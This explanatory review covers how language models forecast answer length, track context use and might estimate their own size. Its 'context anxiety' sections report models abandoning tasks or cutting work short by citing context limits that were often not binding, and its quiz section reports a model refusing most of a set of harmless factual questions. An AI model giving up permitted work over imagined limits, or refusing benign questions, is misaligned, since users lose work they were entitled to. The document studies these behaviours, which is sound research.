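To see whether the forecast improves during the answer, they compared the probe that reads every token with a countdown from the prompt probe's estimate. The table gives the average errors, in tokens, for Llama-3.1-8B.

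| Dataset | Constant guess | Countdown from first estimate | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Counting down | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
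| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across the three models, the probe beat the constant guess in all 20 combinations tested, and it beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them. The hidden states usually gain information about length as the answer develops.

A probe can also do well by learning quirks of one dataset, so Merzouk and colleagues tested each probe on datasets it had not seen. Probes trained on ordinary questions beat the constant guess in 29 of 44 such tests, while probes trained on the counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. In the counting tasks, length depends on a single number in the prompt, so a probe can learn to find that number without learning much about length in general.

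The estimate of the remaining length can also rise in the middle of an answer. One test measured how it changed at the word "Wait", which models often write when they notice a mistake. The larger models hardly ever wrote it on GSM8K, so the test used Qwen3-4B, which wrote it 55 times in 1,287 answers. The estimate jumped by 72.8 tokens on average at "Wait", compared with an average drop of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The model may be revising its forecast because it has more work to do, but the comparison cannot rule out that the probe has only learned that long stretches of text tend to follow the token "Wait". The estimates were also inaccurate. In one example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

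Finally, they tried to change the length of Llama's answers by adding a multiple of *w* to its hidden states at layer 24. GSM8K answers averaged 227 tokens without this change. In the range of multiples they settled on, the average fell to 155 at the most negative setting and rose to 283 at the most positive. The method was less reliable at the other two layers they tried. At layer 16, even a small positive multiple made two thirds of the answers reach the 1,024-token limit. They did not try random directions for comparison or check whether the steered answers were still correct.

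All these results come from answers that ended within the limit, so they do not show whether a model can tell that it will run out of space. This restriction excluded about a third of Llama's long reasoning answers.

### Forecasts and plans

A forecast is information that can be used to predict an answer's length, whereas a plan helps determine that length. Someone who reads "List the fifty US states" can forecast a long answer without influencing it. Similarly, a probe can predict a long answer from a hidden state that represents the question as difficult, even if the network never uses an estimate of length and just generates tokens until the solution is complete. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for this reason. Their steering test shows that changing the hidden state along one direction can alter the length, but the model may not use that direction without intervention.

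*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker definition of planning, under which a model plans whenever a probe on its internal states for the prompt can predict a property of the answer, such as its length or the animal that will appear in a story. The models tested meet this definition, but the paper leaves open whether the encoded information influences the answer. The lengths the models stated when asked were much less accurate than the probes' predictions.

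The case for a plan is stronger in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, predicted the length of this reasoning from the question alone, with correlations above 0.8 across models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They also subtracted the average hidden state for easy mathematics questions from the average for harder ones. The differences pointed in almost the same direction at every level of difficulty and were larger for harder questions. Pushing the hidden state against this direction shortened the reasoning but left the length of the final answer unchanged. It did this by changing the score of the token that ends the reasoning, as one would expect of a signal that controls when to stop.

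They obtained the direction by comparing easy and hard questions, so it may represent difficulty. It would still be a cause of length, but hardly a plan to write a certain number of tokens. *The Halt Vector* (Jayabahu and Adeleke, 2026) adds evidence that the choice of direction matters. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, one direction controlled how long the model reasoned, while a direction that earlier work had linked to value had no effect. Jayabahu and Adeleke then trained the model to behave as if its internal states were always pushed along the first direction, which removed about a quarter of its reasoning without lowering its accuracy. The model had been reasoning well past the point where its answer settled, so whatever determines the length of its reasoning does not closely track how much it needs.

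### A separate network that predicts length

Forecasting length does not require access to the model's own hidden states. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, trained a separate network, LenVM, to estimate at each token how much text another model still has to write. Answers can run from a few tokens to more than 32,000, so LenVM predicts a compressed version of the remaining length. For an answer of *L* tokens, the target after *t* tokens is

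*G*ₜ = −(1 − γ^(*L* − *t*))

where γ is a constant slightly below 1. If γ is 0.999, the target is −0.095 with 100 tokens left, −0.632 with 1,000 and −0.993 with 5,000. It approaches 0 as the answer nears its end, and inverting the formula turns a prediction back into a number of tokens.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, predicted length from the prompt with an average error of 9.8% for mathematics, 14.9% for code and 17.1% for general instructions. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, had errors of 17% to 33%. The target length was a kind of average over 64 answers to each prompt, which removes most of the randomness, so these figures are not comparable with those of Merzouk and colleagues.

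LenVM can also control length by scoring the candidates for each next token and choosing the one whose predicted remaining length is closest to a target. A 1.7-billion-parameter version raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score for hitting an exact length from 36.8 to 67.2 out of 100. LenVM's estimates of remaining length tended to rise at words such as "wait" and "try" and fall at "therefore" and "clearly". This agrees with the result for "Wait" but is ambiguous in the same way, because those words are also part of LenVM's input.

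### Reading the length from a diffusion model's first pass

A forecast of length is easier to observe in diffusion language models, because they do not write from left to right. They start with a prompt followed by a fixed number of blank positions, which they fill in over many passes. Some fill the unused space after an answer with end-of-sequence tokens. Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, used this to predict an answer's length after the first pass, before the model had filled in any positions.

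The first pass gives each blank position *j* a probability φⱼ that it holds an end-of-sequence token. The probability that the answer has ended by position *ℓ* is then

P(ended by *ℓ*) = 1 − Πⱼ (1 − φⱼ)

where the product runs over the blank positions up to *ℓ*. If the first three have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.91. With a threshold of 0.9, the method would keep three positions and delete the rest. The formula treats the positions as independent, which is only an approximation.

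Rossi and colleagues tested this on LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters. On a benchmark of precise instructions, it kept an average of about 135 of the 1,280 blank positions, which saved 98% of the computation and raised accuracy from 48.0% to 54.6%. On GSM8K, it saved half the computation with no significant change in accuracy. Lengths taken at random from the predictions for other benchmarks gave worse results on the instruction benchmark, so the estimate must contain information about the task.

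LLaDA's length forecast appears in its output probabilities, without a trained probe, so it can directly affect where the answer ends. Even so, the model did better when a program enforced its first estimate. The researchers suspect that the surplus space encourages repetition and other errors. If so, LLaDA does not make full use of its forecast.

### Whether a readable signal is knowledge

If a model uses a property, a probe can read it, but a probe can also read properties the model doesn't use, according to *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends testing for use by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku passes this test.

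Merzouk and colleagues have not yet shown that the model uses its natural signal of remaining length, because they added an artificial signal but did not remove the natural one. To test this, they would need to cancel the ordinary variation along the direction *w* while the model writes, and check whether this changes where its answers end more than doing the same along random directions. Their main probe also reads all layers at once, which no single part of the network can do. Probes on single layers were less accurate, so some of the information the main probe uses may not be available at any one point in the network.

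A failed probe is not conclusive either, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress with probes at first because they were probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width.

Even if a model does use its forecast, an outside predictor may be able to match it. On GSM8K, a simple statistical model that used only the words and length of the question achieved half of the prompt probe's improvement over the constant guess. LenVM is a much stronger outside predictor. Zhang and colleagues found that its average error was 26.9%, compared with 32.6% for an existing method that predicts length from the hidden states of the prompt. This shows that an outside model can forecast answer length well from the text alone. It does not show that the hidden states contain less information,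 because LenVM had the advantage of being a whole network trained for the task.

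## How well models estimate tokens used and context left

A model partway through a long task may need to judge whether the rest will fit in its context window. This judgement depends on several lengths, some much easier for a model to estimate than others.

### Four lengths and a limit

Suppose a prompt has *n* tokens, the model has written *a* tokens of its answer, and it needs *r* more to finish. If the context window holds *W* tokens, the room left is

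*W* − *n* − *a*

Services often limit the length of a single answer as well. If that limit is *M* tokens, the model can finish only if

*r* ≤ *W* − *n* − *a* and *r* ≤ *M* − *a*

According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, the company's newest models have a context window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens per request. If the prompt is 900,000 tokens long and the model has already written 20,000, it can write 80,000 more before the window is full. If the prompt is only 100,000 tokens long and the model has written the same 20,000, the window has room for 880,000 more, but the model can write only another 108,000 before it reaches the limit per request.

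A model can estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer so far because both are in its context. Probes on hidden states show that models also encode at least a rough forecast of how much longer the answer will be. The window size can't be estimated from the text in the same way, because nothing in the text depends on it.

Training determines how long a text the model can handle well, but it does little to make the model represent that length as a number. If every training text stops at 8,192 tokens, there is no 8,193rd token to predict, so representing the limit never improves a prediction. Later training could teach a limit indirectly by giving low scores to answers that are cut off. The model would then learn to finish within the limit used in training, which may differ from the limit its users have.

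The serving software sets and enforces the context limit that applies in practice. If a prompt is too long, Anthropic's service returns an error to the developer. If a newer Claude model fills the window while writing, the service stops it and tells the developer why. Chat applications such as claude.ai can instead drop the oldest messages, so the model receives a shorter conversation. With some older Claude models, the service also removes the reasoning that the model wrote in earlier turns. The model never reads past the limit in any of these cases, so it cannot observe where the limit is.

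### Stating the length of a prompt

Prompt length should be the easiest of these quantities to estimate, since the model already has the full text. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 50 prompts of varying length, asked how many tokens each prompt contained, and compared the answers with the providers' reported counts. GPT-5.4 came closest, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate. For longer prompts, the models often gave the same few answers, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400.

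The models repeated the same values for prompts of different lengths, which suggests that they were picking a familiar number of roughly the right size rather than reading from a running count. Shao and colleagues suspect that these numbers come from token counts the models saw in training. The hidden states may still contain better information, since Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted answer lengths much more accurately than the models could state them.

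The tokenizer may explain some of Claude's low answers, because Claude's tokenizers can split text into many more tokens than others do. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) reports that one short instruction for moving a puzzle piece takes about 25 tokens with Claude's tokenizers and about 13 with those of several other companies. A Claude model that relied on the common rule of three quarters of a word per token would underestimate the token count of such text.

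Shao and colleagues also tried adding a hint that gave the token count at a point 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the prompt. Hints made the estimates more accurate, and later hints helped more. Part of the improvement comes from leaving the model less text to estimate. With a hint three quarters of the way through a 10,000-token prompt, the model has to estimate only the last 2,500 tokens. Even if that estimate is off by 40%, the total is off by only 10%. A hint can therefore make the answer much more accurate without making the model any better at estimating length.

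### Counting words and writing to a set length

The benchmark *TASE* ("Token Awareness and Structured Evaluation"; Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models handle lengths that any reader can check. Its "tokens" are English words and Chinese or Korean characters, not the pieces that a tokenizer produces.

In one of its tasks, the model either counts the words in a text or writes a sentence on a given topic with an exact number of words. The lengths range from 5 to 254 words. The English texts for counting are consecutive entries from a list of common words, so the model gets no help from grammar. In another task, the model sorts three texts by length, two of which are about 10% longer or shorter than the third. The table gives scores across all three languages.

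| | Counting and writing to length (%) | Sorting by length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.17 | 96.06 |
| o3 | 93.67 | 89.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.17 | 77.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.58 | 77.30 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.65 | 42.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.27 | 24.70 |

GPT-4.1 put three texts in the right order only slightly more often than the 16.7% expected from guessing. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, since o3 already came close to the human scores.

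Zhao and colleagues report that the best models were nearly as good as people at simple counting but often missed the required length when writing. If both parts of the task have equal weight, a model that always counted correctly but never wrote to the required length would score 50%, which is close to DeepSeek-R1's result. Writing to an exact length is harder because the model has to keep track of what it has written while planning how much is left to write.

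Reasoning models can get around this by drafting the sentence and numbering its words. This works for words because spaces separate them, but to number tokens, a model would also have to know where each one begins and ends. Training on similar problems also helps. After Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on such problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, its score for counting and writing to length rose from 4.87% to 27.22%.

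### Where "context anxiety" comes from

A wrong estimate of the context left matters most for agents, which are models that work through long tasks by calling tools, for example to run a program or open a file. In 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed its context window in surprising ways. *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (Kellogg, 2025) summarises Cognition's account, in which the company had to rewrite Devin for the new model. The model was aware of its context length, aggressively summarised its work near the end, and wrote its thoughts and observations into files.

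*The model that learned to worry*, a blog post by fischerafael, reports that the model took shortcuts and finished tasks early when it estimated that its context window was nearly full. Its estimates of the tokens remaining were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition addressed this by switching on a test version of the model with a one-million-token window.

Igbinedion and colleagues credit Cognition with the term "context anxiety" for this behaviour. The term covers a model's behaviour and its statements about its limits, and does not imply that the model feels anything. In an engineering post, Anthropic uses it for models that wrap up work too early when, by their own estimate, they are approaching their context limit. Its engineers had seen this in Sonnet 4.5. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary, was not enough to prevent it, so they had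 the surrounding program clear the whole context and start a new agent with written notes from the old one.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the behaviour, so they could drop the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of a workaround that a new model can make outdated. The change also suggests that the behaviour came from Sonnet 4.5's training rather than its limited context window, since every model has one. Kellogg guessed at the time that Anthropic had trained the model on the habits of Claude Code, its own coding agent.

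### A test with the Tower of Hanoi

Igbinedion and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of context anxiety, using the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, then the largest, then the *n* − 1 back on top. The shortest solution therefore takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so it is easy to calculate how long a full answer should be.

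Six models each received 30 problems for each of nine puzzle sizes, from 2 to 12 disks, and produced 1,585 usable answers in total. The models had to write their reasoning and then list every move on its own line. A language model acting as judge flagged an answer if the reasoning mentioned that the solution would be too long or impractical to write out. The table gives the share of each model's failures that the paper attributes to context anxiety, meaning the model gave up and cited a lack of room.

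| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 |

The term became known through Sonnet 4.5, which has one of the lowest shares. A puzzle that a model solves in one answer may not trigger the behaviour that Cognition saw in long coding sessions.

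The flags are also fairly unreliable. On a sample of 50 answers, the panel of language models flagged 21.2% of the answers that human annotators had not flagged and missed 20.0% of the answers that the annotators had flagged. The annotators did not agree very well with each other either. A comment like "I cannot print all the moves" may mean that the model believes it has a limit, or that it considers a list of a thousand moves useless to the reader.

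To measure how well models estimate length, the researchers asked each model how many tokens its solution had taken, and calculated

*T* = estimated tokens / actual tokens

They limited the most extreme 1% of values at each end. On average, the estimates were about 24% too high in flagged answers and 19% too low in the others. For a 1,000-token solution, that would mean estimates of 1,240 and 810.

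Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task will require. Their measurement supports this only weakly, because they asked for the estimate after the model had finished its answer. The prompt showed the model its solution and told it to count the tokens in the final answer, excluding the reasoning. This is another test of how well models estimate the length of a given text, and it does not measure how many tokens the model expected to need when it decided whether to continue.

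Abandoned answers could also produce overestimates, even if the model never misjudged the task. Suppose a model lists the first ten moves of a 127-move solution and then stops. The text has about 130 tokens, but a model that calculates the length of the full solution would answer about 1,650. Asking for an estimate before the model begins, and comparing it with the known length of a full solution, would avoid this problem.

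### Accuracy and length

To find out whether context anxiety lowers accuracy, Igbinedion and colleagues fitted the equation

*Y* = α + β*C* + μ + γ + ε

where *Y* is accuracy, *C* indicates context anxiety, μ adjusts for the model, γ adjusts for the number of disks, and ε is the remaining error. The estimate of β was −0.153, so flagged answers were about 15 percentage points less accurate than others after these adjustments. Part of that gap follows from the definition, because a model that declines to write out the solution cannot get it right.

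Among correct answers, the flagged ones were 2,323 tokens (54%) longer than the unflagged ones. The researchers interpret this as a loss of efficiency caused by worry about the limit. But longer reasoning also has more places where a comment about length can occur, so the extra length could be the cause of the flags. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a puzzle about finding the shortest path through a grid, flagged answers were again less accurate, but the correct flagged answers were shorter than the correct unflagged ones. The effect on accuracy therefore seems more robust than the effect on length.

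### When the worry is justified

The paper's largest puzzle may not fit within the models' output limits, judging by the paper's own figures, although the paper treats all its puzzles as small enough. A 12-disk solution has 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 moves, which would take 53,235 tokens at about 13 tokens per move, or 102,375 at Claude's 25 tokens per move.

| Model | Output limit in the test | Tokens for a 12-disk solution |
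|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 64,000 | about 102,000 |
| DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | about 53,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | about 53,000 |
| o4-mini | 128,000 | about 53,000 |

If these figures are right, neither Claude model could have written a full solution, and a statement that the solution would not fit was correct. DeepSeek R1 would have had fewer than 7,000 tokens for its reasoning, assuming that reasoning counts towards the limit, as it does for Claude. But the paper reports that Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles. A solution must average at most 15.6 tokens per move to fit into 64,000 tokens, so the average of 25 may be too high.

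Smaller puzzles are better evidence for context anxiety. With 10 disks, a solution has 1,023 moves and takes about 26,000 tokens even at Claude's rate, which leaves plenty of room. Yet none of the models solved more than 22% of these puzzles. Declining may barely lower the accuracy of a model that lacks the persistence or skill to list a thousand moves without an error, because it would probably have failed anyway.

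In the 12-disk case, a model can estimate the length of its answer by calculating the number of moves from the formula and multiplying by a reasonable number of tokens per move. To know whether the answer fits, it also needs its output limit, which the prompt in this experiment did not mention. At 53,000 tokens, the solution fits comfortably within o4-mini's limit but only barely within Kimi K2 Thinking's.

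### Training models to keep going

Igbinedion and colleagues then tried to reduce context anxiety by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b. They collected solutions from this model and several stronger ones, and kept only correct solutions with no comments about running out of room. They trained the model on the reasoning in these solutions but not on the lists of moves. They trained one version only on puzzles with an even number of disks and tested it on 3, 5 and 7 disks. As a control, they trained another copy on correct solutions without removing those that included comments about running out of room. The table gives accuracy in percent.

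| Puzzle | Before training | Trained on unflagged solutions | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| 5 disks | 76.7 | 83.3 | 46.7 |
| 7 disks | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3 | 30.0 | 23.3 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

On the Tower of Hanoi, the share of flagged answers fell from 28% to 12% with 5 disks and from 63% to 34% with 7. Accuracy changed much less. If each percentage comes from 30 problems, the gain is two extra solutions with 5 disks and one with 7.

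The gain was larger on the 5 × 5 grid, even though the training data contained no grids. The control improved almost as much there, so most of that gain seems to come from training on correct reasoning in general. The best evidence that removing the flagged solutions helped is the result with 5 disks, where the control did far worse.

The training changed how often the model gave up or mentioned the limit, but Igbinedion and colleagues do not report whether it also improved the model's token estimates. The training may have taught the model to keep working regardless of how much room it thought it had, which helps when there is enough room but otherwise wastes computation. After training, the model wrote up to 38,000 tokens even on puzzles it got wrong.

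### Putting the count in the prompt

Developers can tell the model how much context is left so that it doesn't have to estimate. Anthropic's service does this automatically for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The system prompt states the total budget of 200,000 tokens, and after each tool call the service adds a notice such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Anthropic's documentation uses the term "context awareness" for this, but in the terms used here it is knowledge from documentation, because the model reads the number in its prompt.

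This practice has become less common. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Context windows* listed Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 among the models that receive these notices. The current version lists only the two 4.5 models, and Sonnet 4.5 is being phased out. Claude Fable 5.2 and the other recent models get no automatic count. For long conversations, Anthropic now mainly recommends compaction by the service, which does not depend on the model's estimate of how full its window is.

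Developers who want a newer model to pace itself can set a budget for a task. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the service then adds a running countdown to the conversation. The count includes the model's reasoning, tool calls and output, as well as the results that the tools return. In the documentation's example, a model with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks some code for security problems:

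| Step | New tokens | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons and calls a tool | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| The tool returns 2,800 tokens, and the model writes 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| The tool returns 1,200 tokens, and the model writes its report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The developer's program resends the whole conversation at each step, about 20,820 tokens in total, but the countdown counts only new tokens. If the program itself shortens the conversation, the service loses track of how many tokens the model has already used, so the developer has to supply the remaining budget.

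A task budget is separate from the context window. For example, a developer can set a 64,000-token budget for a model with a million-token window. The budget is advisory, so a model may exceed it to finish something it has started. Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 support neither task budgets nor the automatic notices, so developers who want these models to have a token count must add it to the prompt.

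Models can make good use of a token count when they are given one. *Context Language Models* mainly studies agents that edit their own context as if it were a file. Shao and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to shorten its context whenever it passed 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens, and each tool result reported the current size. The model timed its edits to match the instruction, although it had underestimated prompt lengths when it had to guess. In their other experiments, they usually sent a reminder 2,048 tokens before the limit. They describe such hints as a temporary aid until models get better at tracking length.

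These notices make Cognition's account of Sonnet 4.5 harder to explain. If Devin used the standard service, the model received exact figures for the tokens left and still underestimated them. A new figure arrives only after a tool call, so the last one goes out of date as the model writes, but relying on an old figure would make its estimates too high. Perhaps training with such notices taught the model to produce precise figures even when it had no current one to copy. The remedy of switching on the larger window fits the idea that a stated number influenced the model's behaviour. The stated budget matches the window available to the request, so the larger window would probably have raised the figure in the prompt.

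A controlled experiment could separate the effect of the stated number of tokens left from the effect of the text. Researchers would give a model the same half-finished task several times, keeping the real limit unchanged. They would tell it that it had 20,000 tokens left in some runs and 165,000 in others, and give it no figure in the rest. If the model wraps up early only when it reads the low figure, the figure is the cause. If it also wraps up early without a figure, it must be relying on a limit it learned in training or on the length of the conversation.

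## Whether a model could work out its own parameter count and shape

The length of a text and the letters in it are properties of the text a model reads or writes. A network's depth, width and parameter count can't be determined from its output alone, because two networks that differ in all three can produce exactly the same output.

### Different networks with the same output

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the hidden state. If *h* is the hidden state that reaches the layer and *f*(*h*) is the update, the layer passes on

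*h* + *f*(*h*)

Suppose someone adds a 37th layer to gpt-oss-120b and sets the last set of parameters in each of the new layer's two parts to zero. Both parts then add zero to their input, so the layer passes on exactly what it received. The existing 36 layers have 115.7 billion parameters between them, so the new layer adds about 3.2 billion, but the enlarged network gives every token the same probability as before, whatever the prompt.

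Adding an idle layer to a 36-layer network changes none of its answers. If the original answers "How many layers do you have?" with "36" with probability *p* and "37" with probability *q*, the enlarged network does too. The original is therefore right with probability *p* and the enlarged one with probability *q*. Since *p* + *q* can't exceed 1, their average accuracy is at most 50%. Access to internal states would not help, because the hidden state is the same before and after the idle layer. The same argument applies to other dimensions. For example, an extra expert that the router never picks would add about 25 million parameters and change no answer.

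Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish an exact layer or parameter count. A model can still state the right number. For example, OpenAI could train gpt-oss-120b to answer "36", which would be correct. But the number would have come from OpenAI rather than from anything the network detected about itself, and the answer would become wrong if someone added a layer.

Behaviour can still give a lower bound on a model's size, because a network must be at least as large as its abilities require. It can also suggest a likely size, because developers rarely release models with unused layers and tend to build their models in similar ways.

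### How many facts fit in a parameter

The most developed way to get such a bound uses factual knowledge. A model without a search tool has to store the facts it recalls in its parameters. If it has stored *F* bits of facts, and a parameter can hold at most *b* bits, its parameter count *N* must satisfy

*N* ≥ *F* / *b*

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured *b* by training models on controlled sets of facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when quantized to 8 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined, according to an estimate in the 2024 version of the paper. Morris and colleagues later found 3.6 bits per parameter using a different method, so the usual range is 2 to 4.

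For example, if an institution's founding year can be anything from about 1500 to 2025, there are roughly 500 possibilities, and specifying one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. A model that stored 200 million such years would hold 1.8 billion bits, which would require at least 900 million parameters at 2 bits each, or 450 million at 4 bits each. The 450 million figure is safer, because underestimating *b* makes the bound too high.

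Nobody can ask a model 200 million questions, and a short quiz gives a lower bound too small to be useful. A model that answered 1,400 questions correctly, at 9 bits each, would have shown that it stores at least 12,600 bits, which fit into 6,300 parameters at 2 bits each. To get a realistic size from a quiz, researchers have to compare the model's score with the scores of models whose size they know.

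### Estimating size from a quiz

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, built a quiz of this kind. "Probes" here means quiz questions, not classifiers trained on hidden states. The quiz has 1,400 questions that a model can answer only from memory, not by reasoning. Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven levels of 200. A question's level depends on the smallest of these models that answers it correctly.

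| Level | Landmark model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | In what year was the Battle of Hastings fought? |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | In what year was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | In what year was the town of Eliot in York County, Maine founded? |
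| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | In what year was Museu da Misericórdia founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is the mountain Tadekho Hill located? |

Li removed 89 ambiguous questions and gave the rest to 93 open models from 19 developers, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. A model's score *A* is the share of correct answers at each level, averaged over the seven levels. With *N* in billions, the line that best fits the scores is

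*A* = 0.159 · log₁₀ *N* + 0.242

A tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 percentage points. The fit has an R² of 0.910, so the logarithm of size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. To estimate another model's size, Li solves the equation for *N*. Gemma 4 31B scored 47.0%, which gives an estimate of 27 billion parameters, fairly close to the true 31 billion. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion, but OpenAI has not published the true figure.

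To measure the typical error, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from a line fitted to the other 92. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48. Of the 93 estimates, 72% were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for an estimate of 100 billion parameters it runs from about 31 billion to 320 billion. Some errors were much larger. The method put Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

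Factual questions are better than reasoning tests for estimating a model's size, because developers keep improving how well models with the same number of parameters reason. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, size accounted for only 52% of the variation in scores, and scores at a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month. On Li's quiz, release date made no clear difference. A model that estimated its size by comparing its reasoning with that of older models would probably overestimate.

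Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-120b use only some of their parameters for any one token, so quiz scores could depend more on the total parameter count or on the active count. Among the 41 models of this type, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the active count for 41%, as one would expect if facts are spread over all the experts. However, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, point out that most of these models have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between active count and score. In the data from Li's first version, the difference was much smaller, with a median error of a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

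### Why the estimates move

Li's scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so a cautious model appears smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Li's formula converts these scores to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, a 22-fold difference. At the fifth level, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Most of the apparent shrinkage may therefore be a change in when the model declines to answer. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much the two models know or how large they are.

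Refusals make an underestimate more likely but do not guarantee one, because the formula describes an average relationship and can also err upwards, as it did for Nemotron-70B. So Li goes too far in concluding that the estimates for models that often refuse are lower bounds.

Subtracting points for wrong answers would favour models that refuse over models that guess. When Li raised the penalty from zero to two points per wrong answer, the estimated size of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, and that of GPT-4.1 fell from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. The fit to the open models was about equally good either way, so the data do not show which scoring rule is right. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust.

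The estimate for GPT-5.5 shows how much such choices matter. The first version of the paper put it at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found that the code raised any negative score for a level to zero, contrary to the paper's text. Small models guess a lot and would have had many negative scores, so this raised their scores and flattened the line. On a flatter line, the same high score corresponds to a larger model. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

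Sturb and LawrenceC did not believe their own figure either and offered it as evidence that the method is unreliable for such models. Li agreed that giving a single number was a mistake and published the revised version described above, which estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters. Even this range may be too narrow, because only two of the open models used for the fit had more than about a trillion parameters.

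### Whether a model could give itself the quiz

A model could answer Li's questions, but it would have no separate answer key to mark its answers against. If it has memorised the wrong founding year for a town, checking the answer against its memory will confirm the mistake.

A model might be able to estimate its score without an answer key if it could judge how likely each of its answers was to be right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Such a model could get a fair estimate of its score by averaging its confidence over all the questions. *Another Blueprint In The Wall* summarises work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can be usefully calibrated about their own answers, but that this ability does not always carry over to new tasks.

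*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) tested a related ability, whether a model recalls the right amount of information on a topic. After training on enough examples, some models did this well, while others did so only at larger sizes. The topics were individual people, places and events, so a model that passes this test could still misjudge how much it knows in total.

The estimate would have to be very accurate. On Li's line, an error of 5 percentage points in the score changes the estimated size by a factor of 10^(0.05/0.159), or about 2, and an error of 10 points changes it by a factor of more than 4. The errors also tend to be worst on obscure questions, which distinguish large models. When GPT-4.1 failed a question from the top three levels, it gave a wrong answer at least 98% of the time instead of saying that it did not know.

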